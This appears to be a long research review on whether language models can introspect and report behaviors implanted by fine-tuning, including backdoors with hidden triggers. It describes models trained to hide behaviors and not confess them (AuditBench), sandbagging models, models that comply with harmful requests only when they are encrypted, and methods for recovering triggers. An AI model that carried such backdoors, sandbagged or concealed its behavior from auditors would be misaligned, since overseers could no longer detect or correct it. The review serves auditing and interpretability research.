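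They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, without fine-tuning them. A model's internal preference is the difference in the log probabilities it gives the two sentences, log P(S₁) − log P(S₂). Its stated preference comes from a question such as which of the two is better English. The researchers correlated the stated preferences of each model A with the internal preferences of each model B, including cases where A and B were the same. In outline, they fitted

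correlation = β₀ + β₁ × similarity of A and B + β₂ × (1 if A = B, otherwise 0)

If a model has access to its own probabilities, β₂ should be positive, because its answers should match its own preferences better than similarity alone predicts. The set included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random seed for training, so some pairs were very similar.

Song and colleagues found no such effect. Models predicted each other better when they were more similar, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. The result was the same in a second experiment, where models chose between two next words, even on nonsense text with no right answer for the models to agree on.

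This gives another explanation for Binder and colleagues' result but does not refute it. Their models were also poor at predicting themselves before fine-tuning. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the middle position that a model predicts itself better than other models do because it has the same learned abstractions as the model it is predicting, but that this doesn't show it is aware of its own processing.

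Later studies, however, found that models had no advantage over other models in describing themselves. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. The models did no better than chance, and no better than another model judging the same text. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and about each other, and found that a model trained on the other's behavior predicted that behavior as well as the other model did. Both models are small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

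By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behavior more than another model's explanations do, even when the other model is stronger. However, it compared explanations from different model families, so Song and colleagues' objection applies here too. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in frontier models, but adds that success does not transfer easily between models or tasks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed, which seems fair.

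### What changes when the behavior is new

Most of these tests cover behavior that nobody deliberately trained into the model. The experiments on risk-taking and insecure code instead compare a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, or with a copy trained the opposite way. General beliefs about AI assistants can't explain a difference between two versions that share them. So Blandfort and Pawar can be right about ordinary models, and the fine-tuning results can still hold.

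Their explanation of the failures suggests why implanted behavior might be easier to report. They propose that a model can learn to predict a single answer because the information is present in its activations while it processes the prompt. In their account, no single pass through the model contains a tendency that spans many situations, so training can only teach that tendency as a separate fact. But Wang and colleagues found that a constant vector could reproduce the effect of risk training. If ordinary fine-tuning also adds something close to a constant vector, information about the new tendency would be present in every pass, including the one in which the model describes itself. This is speculative, since nobody has compared the two kinds of behavior in this way.

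The reply doesn't rule out that training also changed how the model represents AI assistants in general. Song and colleagues similarly suspect that pretraining text may already link insecure code with statements about writing it.

Running the generic-agent control on a fine-tuned model would address this directly. Before and after risk training, researchers could ask the model in how many of 100 similar choices it would take the gamble, and in how many a capable AI assistant would. If S is its answer about itself and G its answer about the assistant, the part of the change specific to itself is

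(S_after − S_before) − (G_after − G_before)

Suppose training raises S from 20 to 80. If G rises from 30 to 85, only 5 points of the 60-point change in S are specific to the model, whereas all 60 are if G stays at 30. Subtracting the answers given before training also removes any flattering bias that training leaves unchanged.

A stronger experiment would train several copies to gamble at different rates, say 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, and measure how often each one actually gambles. The researchers could then correlate the measured rates with each copy's answers about itself and with its answers about AI agents in general. The answers about AI agents have to come from the trained copies, because an untrained model's answers would be the same for every copy.

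If S and G rose together, the result would still be ambiguous, because a model might use itself as its example of an AI assistant. Blandfort and Pawar saw a hint of this when they asked models to predict named rivals' accuracy on exam questions. The predictions fit the predicting model's own behavior (+0.28) better than the rival's (+0.21). Asking the trained copy about the original model, described as the same system before its fine-tuning, could help resolve the ambiguity. A copy that had only learned a general leaning toward risk would probably rate the original as risk-seeking too. If it gave the original's rate as 20 and its own as 80, and both were about right, it would be much harder to argue that it was describing AI assistants in general.

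## Whether models can report behavior that depends on a trigger

Suppose fine-tuning gives a model a backdoor, so that it gambles when its prompt contains a certain phrase and plays safe otherwise. An accurate self-description would be something like "I take risks, but only when I see that phrase". If fine-tuning simply pushed the model toward the idea of risk in every context, the model could call itself risky but would have no reason to add the condition. It wouldn't get the condition from general knowledge of AI assistants either, since few have such a trigger. Accurate reports of backdoors would therefore be much better evidence of self-knowledge than a model calling itself "bold".

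A model might be able to report that something in the prompt changes its behavior without being able to name the trigger. Naming the trigger is probably harder.

Before asking whether a model can report a triggered behavior, researchers have to check that the behavior depends on the trigger. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measures how often a behavior appears with and without the trigger. If a model gambles 95 percent of the time with the trigger and 90 percent without it, it has mostly learned to gamble whether or not the trigger is present.

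### A failed rerun on Gemma

Betley and colleagues reported in January 2025 that models showed some recognition of a backdoor implanted in them. Wang and colleagues reran the test on Gemma 3 12B and got much poorer results. They trained the model to take risks when a trigger was present and play safe otherwise, using four different system prompts (the instructions that come before a user's message) as triggers. Gemma learned to do this, choosing correctly on nearly all of the examples it had not seen in training. But it answered questions about having a backdoor less accurately than the original model did, whether the researchers trained adapters on all layers, an adapter on one layer, or a single vector.

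The original model had no backdoor, so its claims to have one were false even when they scored points. Gemma's lower score after training therefore doesn't mean that it lost any self-knowledge. Training may only have biased it against that answer. The training examples without a trigger all rewarded the safe option, and denying a backdoor may sound safer than reporting one. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by training another copy to choose the safe option when the trigger is present and the risky one when it is absent. If the guess is right, that copy should report a backdoor more often.

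Training can also lower such scores by making a model less likely to use the words a correct answer requires. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, without a trigger, to leave five common ingredients, such as garlic and butter, out of recipes. The share of answers that avoided all five rose from 4 to about 90 percent. But when asked to list what it avoided, the original model named 0.48 of the five ingredients on average, while the trained models named 0.16 or 0.07, depending on the training method. The trained models also mentioned these ingredients much less often when asked what a professional chef would use, so the lower scores were partly due to training having suppressed the words.

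Yet when Agarwal asked which ingredients the model would personally use, its answers predicted what it then left out with 87.8 percent accuracy, compared with 77.4 percent for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. The model could describe fairly accurately what it would do in a particular case, but it could not state the rule.

### How one fixed vector can produce a conditional behavior

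Wang and colleagues also found that they could implement the backdoor by adding a vector at the last token before the answer. They added the same vector with or without the trigger, but the model gambled only when the trigger was present.

Their tentative explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last token has a query, and each earlier token has a key and a value. The better the query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the last token receives. Adding a vector at the last token changes its query in later layers, and the new query may match the trigger's key more closely. If the trigger's value happens to point in a direction associated with risk, the model then becomes more likely to gamble. This can't happen when the trigger is absent, because there is no such value to copy.

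Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Treat the rest of the prompt as a single token whose value adds −1 to a risk score, and suppose the trigger's value adds +3. The model gambles if the total is positive. Before training, the query's match is 2 with the rest of the prompt and 0 with the trigger. Attention converts these matches into weights:

weight on the trigger = e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.12

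risk score ≈ 0.88 × (−1) + 0.12 × 3 ≈ −0.52

So the model plays safe. Now add a vector that raises the match with the trigger from 0 to 4 and changes nothing else:

weight on the trigger = e⁴ / (e² + e⁴) ≈ 0.88

risk score ≈ 0.12 × (−1) + 0.88 × 3 ≈ 2.52

The model now gambles. Without a trigger, the rest of the prompt gets all the weight and the score is −1, with or without the vector.

To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues ran the model with the vector but gave the last token the queries it would have had without the vector. When they did this at every layer, the trigger stopped working. This shows that the last token's attention matters, but not that the last token attends to the trigger. They call the evidence preliminary.

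If the explanation is right, a model can behave conditionally without representing the rule "gamble if the phrase is present" anywhere, because the condition comes from how the vector interacts with a trigger in the prompt. A question about backdoors that doesn't include the trigger wouldn't produce that interaction, which may be why the self-reports failed. But the adapters failed too, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model needs more than a fixed vector to report a backdoor.

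### What a convincing positive result would need

Wang and colleagues compared the trained models only with the original one, which would not be enough to establish a positive result. Suppose the original model reports that its risk-taking depends on something unusual in the prompt 20 percent of the time, and the backdoored model reports this 60 percent of the time. The increase might come from recognizing the backdoor, or from training on a mixture of risky and safe answers or on prompts that sometimes contain odd phrases. Either feature of the training data could make the model more likely to report that its behavior varies.

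A better control is another copy of the model trained on the same questions, the same phrases and the same proportion of risky answers, but with the phrases placed at random so that they carry no information about whether to gamble. If this copy answers yes 55 percent of the time, only 5 points of the apparent recognition come from the link between phrase and behavior. This control would serve much the same purpose as the questions about AI agents in general that Blandfort and Pawar used.

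Comparing the backdoored copy with the control could also reveal knowledge that a comparison with the original model would miss. If the backdoored copy answered yes 10 percent of the time and the control 2 percent, that would be some sign of recognition, even though the original model's rate was 20 percent. The result on Gemma therefore counts against reliable self-reports but doesn't rule out weak recognition.

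### Why naming the trigger may be harder

Language models often fail to reverse a fact they have learned in one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. When the training facts gave the description first, the largest model supplied the right name 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name. When the training facts gave the name first, the model, given only the description, was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama failed in the same way, although models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt.

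Backdoor training also teaches the model to produce the behavior when it sees the trigger, but naming the trigger requires the reverse, which is producing the trigger from the behavior. Training usually teaches the model to predict only the response, so the model isn't trained to write the trigger.

Despite this failure to reverse facts, known as the reversal curse, the models in *Connecting the Dots* could invert simple functions. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the curse concerns arbitrary links between new names and descriptions. If a model knows that a function adds 14, it can get from 20 back to 6 by subtracting. But a model can't calculate a trigger phrase from the risky behavior it sets off, because almost any phrase could have been the trigger.

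The reversal curse depends on how a model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing text, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved performance on such tasks by training models on text both forwards and backwards, while keeping chosen parts such as names intact.

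For backdoors, reversal training means adding examples that give the model a response and ask for the prompt that led to it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Poisoned to Aware* on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. They told each model what a backdoor is, let it reason in writing and asked it to propose a trigger. They scored the overlap between the best guess and the true trigger from 0 to 1. Both models scored 0 after ordinary fine-tuning. After reversal training they scored 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per question.

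Shen and colleagues say that Betley and colleagues found reversal training effective on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They suggest that their own models were too small or their backdoors too complex. The two studies' questions also differed. Betley and colleagues gave the model an example of the bad behavior, asked for a prompt that would produce it and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. Reversal training gives a model practice at almost exactly this task, so the model could succeed without being able to answer a question about its own trigger.

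### Recalling a trigger or searching for one

Shen and colleagues got much better results by adding reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training favors those that earn a reward. The model proposed a trigger, and the researchers added it to ten prompts to see how often it caused the bad behavior. Effective guesses earned a high reward, especially short ones. Across five backdoors, the trained models' guesses scored from 0.54 to 1.0, compared with at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning.

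The models may be searching for triggers that work more than recalling the implanted ones, since they are rewarded for guesses that work. One backdoor's trigger was a character repeated ten times, but the model settled on five repetitions, which also worked. The coding model found many phrases that caused the bad behavior but were not the implanted trigger. A model recalling its training would be less likely to give these answers.

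Blind search is unlikely to explain all five results, though. One trigger was a sequence of four two-letter strings in an exact order. With 676 possible two-letter strings, there are about 209 billion such sequences, but the training settings allow only about 8,000 guesses. The earlier reversal training had probably made the right strings more likely, so the search didn't start from random guesses.

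Shen and colleagues tested the guesses on a frozen copy of the backdoored model, so they could have separated these possibilities by training a model without the backdoor to guess triggers for that same copy. If that model found the triggers just as quickly, the original result would show skill at searching. If it failed, the backdoored model's own training must have helped.

### When the trigger is in the prompt

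Models do better when they only have to point out a trigger they can see. *backdoor awareness and misaligned personas in reasoning*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment on Qwen3 32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The researchers trained it to give harmful answers when a trigger was present, using examples without written reasoning. They then let it reason and looked at the cases where the trigger produced a harmful answer. The reasoning identified the trigger as the cause in 100 percent of these cases when the trigger was the country Singapore, 25 percent when it was the year 2026 and 60 percent when it was the greeting "heyyy".

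The model might have attributed its behavior to any odd detail in the prompt. To check, the researchers included both Singapore and 2026 in the prompt, only one of which was the real trigger. The model mostly cited the right one, whichever it was. This is good evidence that its reasoning reflected the backdoor, but it didn't have to work back from the effect to an unseen trigger, since both were available as it reasoned. It also made up explanations, such as that fraud might be acceptable in Singapore. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-7B, failed the test.

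When the prompt contains no trigger, newer models still report little. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained Qwen3 14B to reply in French only when a special string appeared in the prompt, which it learned to do almost perfectly. They asked it 100 general questions about its behavior, five times each. For 27 of the questions, at least one of the five answers mentioned switching to French. If all answers were equally likely to mention it, this implies a chance of about 6 percent per answer. Gemma 4 12B mentioned its French backdoor for 17 of the questions and never mentioned two other conditional habits, one of which was formatting replies like a computer terminal.

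Even these figures overstate models' knowledge of their backdoors, because they count any report of the behavior, whether or not it mentions the trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński note that even when an added adapter helps a model describe its behavior correctly, the model often makes up the trigger.

### Whether size or training explains the conflict

Gemma 3 12B accurately described its risk-taking when the behavior was unconditional, so it could answer questions about a learned tendency. Training a different number of layers made a large difference for functions and cities but didn't help with the backdoor, so the number of layers is unlikely to explain the failure. Other differences in training could still explain it, especially since OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

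Model size could plausibly explain the failures to name a trigger, since Shen and colleagues used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and the reported successes came from much larger ones. But the studies also differed in their models, backdoors and questions. A fairer test would train the same backdoor into Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with the same kind of adapter, check that both had learned the behavior equally well, and use the same questions for both. Each model would also need a control copy trained with the trigger phrase placed at random. If only the 70B model recognized the backdoor more often than its control did, size would be the best explanation. If neither did, the difference between Betley and colleagues' result and the one on Gemma would more likely come from the training or the questions.

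## Whether behavior a model does not report can still be read out

Fine-tuned models often do what training taught them without being able to describe it. The model must contain the information, because it affects what the model does. But the information may be inactive when the model answers a question about itself, or it may be active then but fade before it affects the answer. If it fades, a small intervention might be enough to get an accurate report.

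Researchers have two main ways to look for information about behavior that a model does not report. They can train a probe, a small classifier that makes predictions from the model's internal activations, or an adapter that makes the model describe its behavior in words. Success with either method does not show that the model had self-knowledge.

### Banned ingredients

Agarwal used two kinds of training for the recipe models that avoided five ingredients but could hardly list them. In supervised training, the model imitated its own recipes with each banned ingredient replaced by a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter. In reward-based training, it wrote recipes freely and received a higher reward for leaving out more of the five ingredients. Agarwal expected reward-based training to harm the model's ability to list its constraints less than supervised training would, because the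 model would have to infer what earned the reward.

Both methods kept the banned ingredients out of recipes about equally well, but the reward-trained model listed fewer than half as many of those ingredients as the supervised one. When asked what a professional chef would use, the untrained model included at least one of the five banned ingredients for 93 percent of dishes, the supervised model for 36 percent, and the reward-trained model for 14 percent. Agarwal argues that reward training suppressed the five words everywhere because the reward depended only on their absence, while the supervised model was also learning to imitate the rest of each recipe. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients to the supervised training did not help.

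Agarwal then used probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict which of the five ingredients the recipe would lack. The best probe was right 83.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for guessing from each ingredient's overall rate and 87.8 percent for the model's own answers about what it would personally use. Agarwal concludes that the model can access the information and fails only when asked to list its constraints.

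This conclusion is doubtful. As Agarwal points out, a recipe may lack soy sauce because of the training or because the dish never contains it, so a probe that only detected the cuisine would also beat the guess. The probe's gains came almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar, which some cuisines use much more than others.

The figures also don't fit a trained model. Garlic was missing from only 19 percent of dishes in the probe's data, but a model that leaves out all five ingredients in about 90 percent of its recipes must leave out garlic at least that often. The paper doesn't specify which model the probe was reading, and 19 percent looks more like the rate for an untrained model. If so, neither the probe's accuracy nor the model's 87.8 percent is evidence about the trained constraint. The damage to listing was measured separately, so that result is unaffected.

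### Information in the wrong layers

There is better evidence that a model can hold information it fails to report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the earlier experiment in which a model learns the random preferences of 100 characters from their choices. They saved copies of Qwen3 32B during training. An early copy's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. In a later copy, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included any reports.

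Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained adapter from more and more layers to see what had changed. The later copy responded to the removals five or six layers earlier in the network than the early copy did, so the preferences seem to have moved to earlier layers. The researchers suspect that the parts of the model that put preferences into words can use only what earlier layers supply.

In another experiment that supports this idea, Qwen3 14B could not report its preferences accurately when researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Wang and colleagues also found that adapters on all layers did worse than an adapter on one well-chosen layer. They suspected overfitting, but the all-layer adapters may also have stored the hidden function or city too late in the network for other circuits to use it.

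### One adapter for many fine-tuned copies

If a model has information about its behavior but can't report it, training might teach it to do so. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a favorite topic, such as basketball, that it worked into its answers only after a secret code. They trained an adapter on 4,660 of these versions to make each one name its topic, then tested it on the other 100. With the adapter, the models' answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.21 without it. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character that was not in its training data.

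In a further experiment on latent facts, each model was fine-tuned on 100 invented news stories that expanded on a single headline but did not include it. A new adapter, trained on thousands of these models, could recover the headlines for models it had not seen. But an adapter trained to recover topics was almost useless for recovering headlines, and vice versa.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a much wider range of behaviors, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained hundreds of copies of the model, each with a known behavior. One adds errors when asked to fix spelling, and another mentions tidal pools whatever the subject. For each copy, they wrote a first-person description of its behavior. They then trained a single LoRA adapter, called the introspection adapter, so that every copy gives the description written for it when asked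 general questions, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics. Finally, they attached the adapter to fine-tuned models that were not used to train it and asked the same kinds of questions.

Let M be the original model, Δᵢ the weight change that gives copy i its behavior, and A the introspection adapter. For a question x and the correct description y, training minimizes

L(A) = −average of log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

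over all the copies and questions. Only A changes during this training. Since all the copies share the same A and get similar questions, the adapter can't succeed by memorizing one description. It has to make the answer depend on Δᵢ.

After this stage the adapter still makes up many behaviors. To reduce this, Shenoy and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. They set aside a tenth of the behaviors, let the adapter describe the models that have them, and ask another language model to score each description from 1 to 10. The better answer y⁺ must score at least 7, and the worse answer y⁻ must score at least 2 points less. They also pair correct descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviors. The standard DPO loss for one pair is

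−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

where p is an answer's current probability, p₀ its probability before this stage, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls as the adapter favors y⁺ over y⁻ more than it used to.

### Correct reports and invented ones

Training on more categories of behavior made the adapters more accurate. For Qwen3 14B, adapters trained on one category correctly described new behaviors from the training categories 20.5 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent for an adapter trained on seven. Without an adapter, the rate was below 10 percent.

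AuditBench is a harder test, made up of 56 models that were each trained to have a hidden behavior and not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. At least one guess was right 59 percent of the time when the agent could use the introspection adapter, and 53 percent with the next-best tool. The improvement is modest, but the adapter had learned from models that were not trained to hide their behavior in this way.

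The researchers also tested the adapter on nine models that complied with harmful requests only if the requests were encrypted. Another model made five guesses based on the adapter's output. These guesses included the loss of refusals 57.8 percent of the time but never mentioned the encryption. In one successful case, the first guess was that the model plays down medical emergencies, a behavior the adapter often makes up.

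Many of the false reports describe behaviors from the adapter's own training set. This was clearest with two models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. With the adapter attached, 33.0 percent of their answers described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8 percent for other misaligned models. But a typical answer was that the model would get questions on current events wrong unless the user gave a password, which is true of the sandbagging models in the training set, not the ones under test. Shenoy and colleagues say they can't rule out that the adapter was responding to some incidental similarity between the two groups.

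The mix of training examples also affects what the adapter reports. When the researchers added many models with harmless behaviors to the training set, the average rate of correct reports of misaligned behavior on AuditBench fell from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. The models under test had not changed, so a low rate doesn't show that they contain little information about their behavior.

### An adapter for a single model

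The adapters that Kutsyk and Zieliński train need no collection of labeled models. Their method, called SAR (Stabilized Adapter for self-Report), uses only the model under study and its fine-tuning data. They record the model's activations on up to 500 prompts from those data and on the same number of ordinary prompts, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction v of the learned behavior. The part of the adapter's loss that pushes the model's activations toward v is

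max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

where h is those activations as the model answers general questions about itself. The push stops once the cosine similarity of h and v reaches 0.2. The example answers used in training name no particular behavior, so the adapter can't learn the right description from them.

They tested seven implanted behaviors in Qwen3 14B, including switching to French and adding poison to fish recipes, and a control model with no hidden behavior. SAR got some correct reports of all seven behaviors. Its hit rate averaged 0.66 over the eight models, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter. A question counts as a hit if at least one of five answers is right, so these rates overstate both methods' reliability. If each answer independently had a 20 percent chance of being right, the hit rate would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67.

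Invented behaviors made up 29 percent of all answers with SAR and about twice that, 59 percent, with the introspection adapter. A language model labeled the answers, and when independent raters checked its labels, the introspection adapter's rate was only 1.3 to 1.7 times SAR's.

The introspection adapter was also inconsistent. Its hit rate was 1.00 for a model that put French phrases into English answers and 0.00 for a model that switched to French entirely. When the researchers retrained the phrase-inserting behavior with a higher-rank LoRA adapter and other settings, the hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. SAR stayed between 0.61 and 0.81 across the versions. An auditor using an introspection adapter could therefore miss a behavior because of the settings used to train it, even if the behavior itself is the same.

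SAR's main drawback is that it needs the fine-tuning data, which an auditor could simply read. It is more useful when the model has learned something the data don't make obvious. One model trained only on wrong answers to trivia questions also came to give false answers on other subjects. A language model classified 420 of its 500 answers with SAR as describing this broader habit, for example by reporting a tendency to say untrue things. However, raters who checked such classifications across the study upheld only about 30 percent of them.

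### Changes nobody intended

Fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, and nobody has written a description of the change for an adapter to learn. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, based the descriptions on measurements. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. They tested each one on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and had a language model score the answers from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. The shift in a category is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original model's. They counted a shift of less than 0.08 in either direction as no change, and one of 0.60 or more as substantial.

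They then trained adapters to report these shifts, for example by saying that the model had become slightly riskier on cyberattacks. Besides the standard introspection adapter, they built one that receives the output of the original weights and what fine-tuning adds to it as separate inputs at each layer. They also trained a probe on the same activations. The table gives averages of accuracy and of macro-F1, a score that gives rare answers the same weight as common ones.

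| Test | Most common answer | Probe | Standard adapter | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| New models, new categories | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

Without an adapter, the fine-tuned models did worse than random guessing. The adapters improved on this, but they could have succeeded with new categories on familiar models by guessing from the categories they were trained on. An adapter could learn during training that a certain model had become riskier on violence and fraud, then guess that it had also become riskier on financial advice.

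It can't do this in the last row, where the results are much weaker. When predicting whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither, the standard adapter was less accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The new adapter beat that guess by 8 percentage points on Qwen and 1 on Gemma. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the classification results show no clear practical advantage over a probe. But unlike the probe, an adapter can describe in free-form text how the model changed, and both adapters did this much better than the fine-tuned models alone.

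### Revealing knowledge or decoding a weight change

If an introspection adapter makes a model correctly report that it keeps mentioning tidal pools, the model may already have represented this fact about itself and lacked only a way to report it. Or the adapter may have learned from hundreds of labeled model copies how different weight changes affect the activations, and which descriptions match each change. Goel and colleagues describe their adapter as learning a mapping from weights to descriptions, though they also present the method as a use of introspection. Shenoy and colleagues think their adapters draw out an ability the model already has, but they don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense Binder and colleagues use.

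Their main evidence is that the adapter needs to contain little. On Qwen3 14B, a rank-1 adapter on one layer reached 68.9 percent of the full adapter's performance. Even a single fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports, which was low without an adapter. This vector is the same for every fine-tuned copy, so it can't contain a table that matches weight changes to descriptions. The differences between the reports must come from the copies themselves.

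But the copies may contribute only the behavior. Shenoy and colleagues studied one behavior, adding warnings about hazards and protective gear, by translating the activations at each layer into words. Without the introspection adapter, related words appeared in the middle layers but faded before the last layers. A model trained to write about protective gear in every answer may have such words active because it is likely to write them, not because it represents a fact about its own behavior. The fixed vector could then work by letting those words reach the output when the question is about the model.

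Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an accurate readout is not enough to establish introspection. A model also uses its own activations when it classifies the sentiment of a text, and nobody calls this introspection. In their view, introspection requires that the answer depend on something the input doesn't reveal and that the model represent something about its own states. Introspection adapters meet the first condition, because different copies of the model answer the same question differently, but the adapters' accuracy doesn't show whether they meet the second.

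A useful control would be to train a separate model on the same labeled copies to describe each one from its activations. If it described new copies as well as the adapter does, the adapter's success would not require self-knowledge. The probe in the study of alignment shifts is a simple version of this control, and it often matched the adapters.

Another control is a model that has seen the training data without learning the behavior. If an adapter still reports the behavior, it must be picking up a trace of the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested copies of the model saved while it was learning to switch to French. SAR's hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had mostly not learned the behavior, and rose above 0.50 once it had. SAR therefore does more than repeat the training data. However, it takes a direction from the model's activations on its fine-tuning prompts and builds it into the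 self-description, so it doesn't show that the behavior was already active when the model described itself without SAR.

Shenoy and colleagues could run this control too, because some of their training copies never showed the intended behavior in tests. Leaving these copies out of the adapter's training made little difference. It would be more informative to test an adapter's descriptions of new copies that also don't show their intended behavior.

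One experiment counts against the idea that the adapter simply decodes weight changes. All the training copies were made from a model that already had a hidden behavior, and the adapter was never trained to report that behavior. Because every copy had it, no weight change in the training set corresponded to it. The starting model never reported the behavior without the adapter, but with the adapter attached it did so 8 percent of the time in one case and 10 percent in another. These adapters often invent behaviors, so the same adapter should also be attached to a model without the behavior. If that model claimed to have the behavior just as often, the result would not be evidence that the adapter helps a model report behavior it actually has.

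The most direct control would test whether the report and the behavior have the same cause inside the model. Atkinson and colleagues tried this on models without introspection adapters. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character, with one adapter on top of the early copy of Qwen3 32B and the other on top of the later copy. For each adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to the model's choices and to its reports. The cosine similarity between these two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

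All the accurate models used the later copy and all the inaccurate ones used the early copy, so the measure may only be distinguishing between these two copies. Researchers would need to test it on models from many separate training runs. They could then apply it to a model with an introspection adapter and disable the parts that produce the behavior, to see whether the report disappears too. A decoder that read the cause of the behavior directly would also pass this test, but its reports would at least change when the behavior did.

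## Whether the abilities grow with model size

Most of the experiments described so far used open models with at most 70 billion weights, or OpenAI models that the company has since replaced. If the abilities grow with size, current frontier models may be able to infer and report much more than these models could; otherwise, the older results are still a fair guide to what current models can do.

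Size normally means the number of weights. Companies often keep this number secret for their commercial models, so a comparison between two such models may be between an older model and a newer one, or a cheap one and an expensive one. The evidence on size is best for the simplest ability, acting on a fact that the training text states outright.

### Acting on stated facts

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues ran their chatbot experiment on four sizes of GPT-3 (ada, babbage, curie and davinci) and on LLaMA-1, an early family of open models from Meta, at 7 and 13 billion weights. Curie had 6.7 billion weights and davinci 175 billion. The training set again had three hundred paraphrases of each chatbot's description, but it now also had 50 examples of each of three extra chatbots following their descriptions, so that the models could learn that a description predicts a chatbot's replies. The seven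 chatbots in the test still had no examples. Adding the examples of the extra chatbots raised davinci's score from 17 to 37 percent.

The table gives average scores in percent. The last column is calculated from the published scores for each chatbot and excludes Quokka, which only has to answer everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest".

| Model | All seven chatbots | Without Quokka |
|---|---|---|
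| GPT-3 ada | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-3 babbage | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-3 curie | 29 | 18 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 37 | 25 |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 22 | 13 |
| LLaMA-1 13B | 23 | 11 |

For GPT-3, the average score rises with each increase in model size, although the two smallest models could do little except repeat Quokka's phrase. Davinci, the largest model, also scored highest with each of the seven prompt formats the researchers tried. The researchers also report improvement with size for LLaMA-1, but with this prompt the two sizes are only about a point apart, and the smaller model is slightly ahead when Quokka is excluded.

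The scores that make up the average also varied widely between chatbots. From ada to davinci, the score rose from 0 to 60 percent for giving a country's calling code and from 0 to 70 percent for giving the opposite of an adjective, but all four sizes scored 0 at replying in German as Pangolin. In a harder version of the experiment, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", and the models had to use a fact from another fine-tuning document, that this assistant was Pangolin. Here, GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions, but only with one particular prompt. LLaMA-1 13B, which has less than a tenth of davinci's weights, had the best average score in that version, at 9 percent.

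Davinci may have done better with calling codes partly because it knew more of them. A model can fail this test because it doesn't connect the chatbot with its description, or because it can't do what the description asks. Let A_in be how often a model succeeds when the instruction is in its prompt, and q the share of that success it keeps when the instruction was only in its training data. Its score is then

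A_out = A_in × q

Suppose A_in is 40 percent for a small model and 80 percent for a large one, and q, the ratio of A_out to A_in, is one half for both. A_out then doubles from 20 to 40 percent, even though the large model is no better at using what it read in training. Berglund and colleagues found that A_in also rose with size, and by more than A_out from curie to davinci, while q followed no clear pattern. General competence therefore explains some of the growth in A_out, but it is hard to tell how much.

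The researchers repeated the experiment with a different set of language tasks, keeping only those that curie could do when the instruction was in its prompt. Scores again rose with model size. This makes it less likely that davinci beat curie only because curie couldn't do the tasks, though ada and babbage may still have been unable to do them.

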